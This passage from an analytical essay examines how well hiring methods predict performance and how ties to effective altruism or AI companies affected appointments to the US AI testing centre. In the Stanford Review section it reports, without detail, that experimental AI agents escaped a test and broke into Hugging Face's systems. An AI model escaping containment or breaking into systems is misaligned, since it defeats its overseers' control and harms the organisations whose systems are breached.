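The error came from the correction for range restriction. Researchers raise the correlation to allow for the applicants who weren't hired. They work out how far to raise it by comparing the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among staff. Only studies that tested people before hiring them have both numbers, but researchers had applied the correction from those studies to all the others.

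Yet in about 80% of the studies, the people tested were existing employees who had got their jobs in some other way. Suppose an employer hires the best half of its applicants by interview, and a researcher then gives the staff an intelligence test. Interview scores and test scores are only loosely related, so the staff's test scores will vary nearly as much as the applicants' would have, and the correlation needs very little correction. The coding test at MATS, however, helped to decide who got in, so a larger correction might be justified there.

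*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the revised correlations for a wider audience. The last column uses the same formula as for the MATS fellows.

| Way of judging applicants | Correlation with job performance | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
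| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions and the interviewers mark the answers against standards they agreed beforehand. In an unstructured one, the interviewer talks with the candidate and forms an impression. Sackett and colleagues later cite a still lower estimate of 0.23 for mental ability, though other psychologists think they have corrected too little and that intelligence tests predict performance better than this. The table has no row for degrees because the researchers don't estimate their effect.

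The top methods mostly test people on something close to the job itself. Using several methods together also helps. When Sackett and colleagues tried every possible combination of up to five methods, the average correlation was 0.47, or a 66% chance of picking the better of two people. That is about as good as MATS's best year after adjustment.

Years of experience are the weakest predictor in the table, and a larger study of experience also found weak results. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers and concluded that the measures of experience employers normally use are poor predictors of both performance and whether people stay. Measures of experience with particular tasks did predict how well people did in training, but only a few studies examined this.

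Ruth's sixteen years at the aviation regulator could still help her case if the charity tests what she learned there. The number of years is a poor guide, because one person might spend them learning how airlines hide mistakes and another doing routine paperwork. Tests of job knowledge predict performance well, so the charity could ask both finalists to draft a rule that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents. Anything useful Ruth learned ought to show in her draft, and two people could mark both drafts without knowing who wrote them.

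Range restriction may also make experience look less valuable than it is. Employers rarely hire someone with no experience for a job that seems to need it, and when they do, the person usually has some other strength. Hardly anyone has studied how inexperienced people perform in senior jobs, such as running a ministry's legal department. Many of the jobs studied are also probably ones where a newcomer catches up within a year or two, while a lobbyist's contacts may keep growing for decades.

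The advice about interviews and work samples probably carries over best to engineering jobs, where an employer can set a realistic task and see fairly soon whether the code works. But *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how software companies use these methods, and warns against treating the rankings as settled. Employers can use the same methods for policy jobs, for example by asking applicants to write a memo, but a short test can't show whether a senator's staff will return an applicant's calls.

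How well a method works also varies a lot from place to place. Structured interview scores have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation is below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. A large company can check its own records to see whether it is one of those settings. A charity that hires two people a year would need decades to collect enough data. It would do better to borrow methods that have a good record elsewhere and use them carefully, for example by having interviewers write down their scores before they talk to each other.

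A more serious problem for AI safety is that nearly all of this research measures good work by supervisors' opinions. That is reasonable when a supervisor can see whether customers are happy. In AI safety, results are slow and unclear, so a supervisor's rating of a researcher may reflect little more than whether the two of them think alike.

Selecting researchers is hard even in older fields. Brass et al. (2025) studied admissions to American programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists, and found that none of the information universities had about applicants predicted how well they did on the course, how much research they did later, or where they chose to work. These programmes are very selective, so the students, like the MATS fellows, had all passed a demanding screen.

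Effective altruists running a student fellowship at Yale got a similar result when they tested their own judgement. They scored applicants in interviews for two years, and *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that they found no evidence that the scores predicted who stayed involved. The next autumn, the organisers happened to admit everyone they interviewed, so people with low scores got a chance too, which rarely happens in hiring.

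MATS could do this cheaply by giving ten places in each programme to people chosen by lottery from those who narrowly missed an offer. After three programmes, it could compare these 30 people with the fellows it had picked. If the two groups did equally well, the last stage of selection would be adding little. A sample of 30 would be enough to detect only a large difference.

### Experts and good forecasters

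Some jobs in the field consist largely of making predictions. A grantmaker has to guess which research will matter in five years, and a policy adviser has to guess what AI models will be able to do by the time a law takes effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gives some idea of whether specialists are better at making such predictions.

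The institute recruited 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or catastrophic risks in general, and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, who mostly weren't specialists in any of these subjects. Over several months they made predictions alone, argued about them in teams and revised them. The arguments changed few minds. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

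Nobody can check those answers yet, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years. In 2025 the institute scored the ones whose answers were known. Across all the subjects, it found no significant difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters, who had a record of good predictions.

The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups were badly wrong. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests by 2025, and progress was faster than almost anyone in the tournament had expected. On average, the experts had given a probability of about 25% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. For one of the four, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

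Four questions is a small sample, and these four are nearly the same question. Anyone who in 2022 expected rapid progress, for good reasons or bad, would have done well on all of them. The results also can't separate the effect of domain experience from that of context. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the experts will have known the arguments from LessWrong as well as from their own research.

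This matters little for engineering jobs, because an engineer can build a good test of a model without knowing when the next model will arrive. It matters more for grantmaking and policy strategy, where an employer could reasonably ask applicants for predictions they have already made in public and check how they turned out. This would be fairer to outsiders than a vocabulary quiz, since anyone can post forecasts online for free. But building a record would take a year or more, and it wouldn't settle the largest disagreement, because people in the tournament who were more accurate about the near future were no more likely to agree with one another about extinction.

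## When do ties to effective altruism or an AI company cost someone a government post?

Governments want to hire people they trust as well as people who will do the job well, while research on hiring mostly assumes that employers want whoever will do the job best. A government may distrust a candidate because of where she used to work or which movement she belongs to. The US government's AI testing centre keeps having this problem because it needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people have worked for the companies that build those models or come from the communities that worry about them.

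The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in the science of measurement. AI companies agreed to voluntarily share details of their models with the centre.

### Paul Christiano

In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of new models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he had a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered a method of training models using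 people's ratings of their answers. He had then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started the model-testing project that became METR. The announcement lists no earlier government job.

Christiano was probably among the people best qualified to test AI models, but he also had links to effective altruism. Before his appointment was official, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it because they feared his ties to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

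VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the size of the "revolt" is unclear. It's also hard to know how much of the anger was about effective altruism and how much was about the rush.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work the president had specifically asked the institute to do, such as assessing whether AI could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. But he also thought NIST's scientists had reason to be nervous, because they were used to carefully measuring things that exist and the institute was going to measure hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made the agency's best scientists quit.

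Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, so his ties to effective altruism brought him bad publicity but didn't keep him from getting the post. Elizabeth Kelly was the director, and the colleagues who joined the leadership with Christiano had very different careers. Mara Campbell had managed operations for 300 staff elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Adam Russell, an anthropologist, had spent more than a decade running government research programmes, and Mark Latonero had worked on AI policy at NIST and the White House. A team like this can combine technical knowledge with experience of government, so no single person needs both. Its members are also more likely to challenge each other's assumptions.

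### Collin Burns

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said earlier governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre, but replaced him within days. Burns had studied for a PhD at Berkeley, led research at OpenAI on whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, and most recently worked at Anthropic.

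Having Anthropic on a CV was a disadvantage at the time, because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a supply chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations had access to.

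Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. The Washington Post reported that the administration removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary by MeriTalk, which covers government technology. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In this version, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else.

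The articles even disagree about whether Burns ever had the job. MeriTalk says he resigned as director, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says he left after four days. Mitchell's article first said that Burns would leave the centre, but now says the department had intended to appoint him.

Both accounts could be true, since "a different direction" isn't a reason, and the department may have changed direction because the White House told it to. The Post's account is more convincing because it explains why the department would change its mind so soon after choosing Burns. The department presumably already knew about Anthropic, since applicants usually list their last employer. Emails between the White House and the department would settle the matter, as would the date when anyone first approached his replacement. If that was before the White House asked about Burns, the official account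 would be much more convincing.

Neither account mentions effective altruism or any objection to his degrees or experience. The administration's main attacks on the movement came five months later.

### Chris Fall

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a neuroscientist by training and had a doctorate. In Trump's first term he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for a large share of American research in physics and chemistry. Unlike Burns, he hadn't built AI models for a living. The Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership".

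In June, while Fall was director, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models because of their hacking abilities. It lifted the order about two weeks later. Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that nobody gave a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in April the department introduced him as "the next Director" and its published statement didn't mention a time limit.

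Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November it still hadn't, and Raman was doing both jobs.

### The centre now

The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The whole budget would pay for 29 engineers at the $340,000 minimum in Anthropic's job advert. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked the government to give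 the centre more money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law to make the centre permanent.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that staff will soften their findings to please the president or the AI companies. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

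The White House pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. No law gives the force any authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who had spent part of September attacking effective altruism on television.

### The campaign against effective altruism

Hegseth had already attacked effective altruism in February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In a statement quoted in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, he accused the company of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to gain a veto over military decisions.

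The wider campaign began in September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

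A memo then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare, and that it "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser named Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the network's founders. Both have denied being effective altruists. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

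Some of the hostility was more about politics and personality than philosophy. Sources told Curi and Caputo that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians". One senior official said colleagues had advised months earlier against a meeting between Amodei and the president because Amodei was "a little too weird". Effective altruism also drew criticism from a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

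Forlini suggests that the campaign aimed to discredit worries about AI before they turned into laws. If so, it doesn't seem to have worked. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not have caused the increase, because the public was also reading about AI agents breaking into companies' computers.

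Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, replied in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, a newsletter post published by Jamil (2026). He pointed to the $1.4 billion that donors had given through GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities and expects those gifts to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to "shrimp over families", but it has little bearing on whether an effective altruist should run an AI testing centre.

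### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed version of the charge is Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its experimental AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

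Wang tries to connect the two non-profits to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

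These links are real, and readers of the open letter might have wanted to know about them, but they are weak evidence of a plot. The Future Fund closed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, a figure it would be unlikely to publish if it were trying to frighten people.

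The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is weaker still. Wang notes that Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. But Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has also said that many colleagues considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed, which suggests that he isn't working for Anthropic's benefit.

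To show premeditation, Wang would need a plan from before 21 July, or messages in which the organisers agreed to use the incident for a purpose they kept from the signatories. Campaigners of every kind organise letters within a week of alarming news, and people who had worried about rogue AI for ten years would have reacted quickly even if nobody had coordinated them.

### Why a government might turn someone away

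A better reason than these to care about a candidate's ties is that they can make even sound work look biased. During the two weeks in June when Anthropic couldn't offer its best models abroad, tests by Fall's staff helped the company. Nobody could accuse him of doing his old colleagues a favour, because he had never worked there. If Burns had been director, rival companies would have been suspicious even if the tests were perfect.

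Selling shares and staying out of tests of Anthropic's models may be enough for a junior researcher, but it works badly for a director. A director has to divide a small budget between companies, and each decision about OpenAI also affects Anthropic. Christiano had a milder version of this problem because he had started the project that became METR, and the institute might have wanted to hire METR or copy its tests.

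Ties to a donor can raise the same suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House and then brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from the think tank. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2024 that arrangements like this let big AI companies shape policy from the inside.

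Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so no donor paid for his work in the White House. He had also spent his career arguing that America should stay ahead of China in AI, which explains the chip limits more simply than a favour to Moskovitz does. Still, an outsider would struggle to tell which explanation is right.

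Shared assumptions are harder to deal with than financial conflicts of interest, which an official can resolve by selling shares. A director who thinks the greatest danger is an AI that escapes human control will spend the budget on tests for that, and may not notice that he has left little money to test for discrimination or fraud. If most of his colleagues came from the same forum, they may not notice either, which is roughly what the NIST scientists seem to have feared.

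People also worry about officials' loyalty. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a criticism from the left, points out that Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. The hire caused an uproar. If the movement can offer her a job despite her conviction, it can presumably offer one to an official leaving government, who may keep that in mind while writing rules the movement's members care about.

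Voters elect a president partly to change policy, and he can't do that if the people under him are working against the changes. An administration in a public fight with Anthropic could reasonably hesitate to give a sensitive job to someone who had just left the company, even if the administration had no complaint about that person.

### Why it might regret doing so

Excluding people with these ties leaves very few candidates. Suppose 100 Americans know enough to lead tests of the most advanced models, 70 of them have worked for a leading AI company, and 12 of the other 30 have links to effective altruism. Ruling out both groups leaves 18 people. If one in ten would accept a government salary, the government has about two candidates instead of ten. On average, the best of ten people picked at random is better than 91% of the pool, while the best of two is better than only 67%.

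These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the government can identify the best candidate. If employers are as bad at ranking good applicants as the MATS results suggest, having fewer candidates to choose from does less harm than in this example. But most people learn to test an AI company's models by working there, so the 18 remaining candidates would probably know less on average than the 82 ruled out.

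It's also hard to decide who counts as an effective altruist, because the movement has no leader or membership list. One supporter told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that it is based on values, not identity, and that people can interpret those values differently. A government could ask a question with a definite answer, such as whether someone has taken a grant from Coefficient Giving. If it goes by forum accounts and old conference talks, as Wang does, it will exclude people who were briefly involved years ago and disliked it. The White House memo even counts Daniela Amodei's marriage against her.

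A fair rule would also apply to everyone. The administration that dropped Burns had given David Sacks waivers to work on AI policy while he kept hundreds of investments in technology companies. An investor's stake can rise in value while he is in office, whereas a former employee who has sold his shares gains nothing. If conflicts of interest were the concern, Sacks should have worried the White House more than Burns did. Both sides also have shared assumptions. For example, a director who agreed with Trump that the danger is a hoax would have little reason to look for it.

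Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a related complaint in June. He generally wants less regulation of AI, but he said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", and he warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Companies have less reason to cooperate with a testing centre if they think its findings will depend on which companies the president likes.

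The biggest loss may be the people who never apply. An engineer who posted on the forum as a student and now works at Google DeepMind will have read about Burns, and she may decide not to move to Washington for a job she could lose in four days. Journalists won't report on her decision because she was never fired.

### What three appointments can show

If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because the White House distrusted his last employer, even though the Commerce Department was satisfied with his qualifications. This one case would show that political trust can override both credentials and experience. But assuming Fall wanted to stay, political trust wasn't enough to keep him in the job for more than three months.

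The three appointments don't show how often this happens. To find out, a researcher would need to know everyone the department considered, including those it quietly dropped, and why candidates left the list. Christiano's case differs from the others in too many ways to help much. He had a different job, under a president who wanted the institute to work on the dangers Christiano had spent years studying.

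The cases of Burns and Fall also can't show whether an AI researcher or an experienced science administrator makes the better director. Burns never had time to do anything. Three months is too short to judge Fall, who could hardly have hired a team and designed a new set of tests before he left. A fair comparison would take directors who had each served for several years and count how many dangerous abilities the centre found before a model's release and how many came to light only afterwards. Nobody outside the government could make that comparison now, because the centre has stopped publishing its results.

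Britain's institute has had senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind since its early days, but it also has eight times as much money as the American centre. If it finds more dangerous flaws, the reason may be its funding rather than its leaders' backgrounds.
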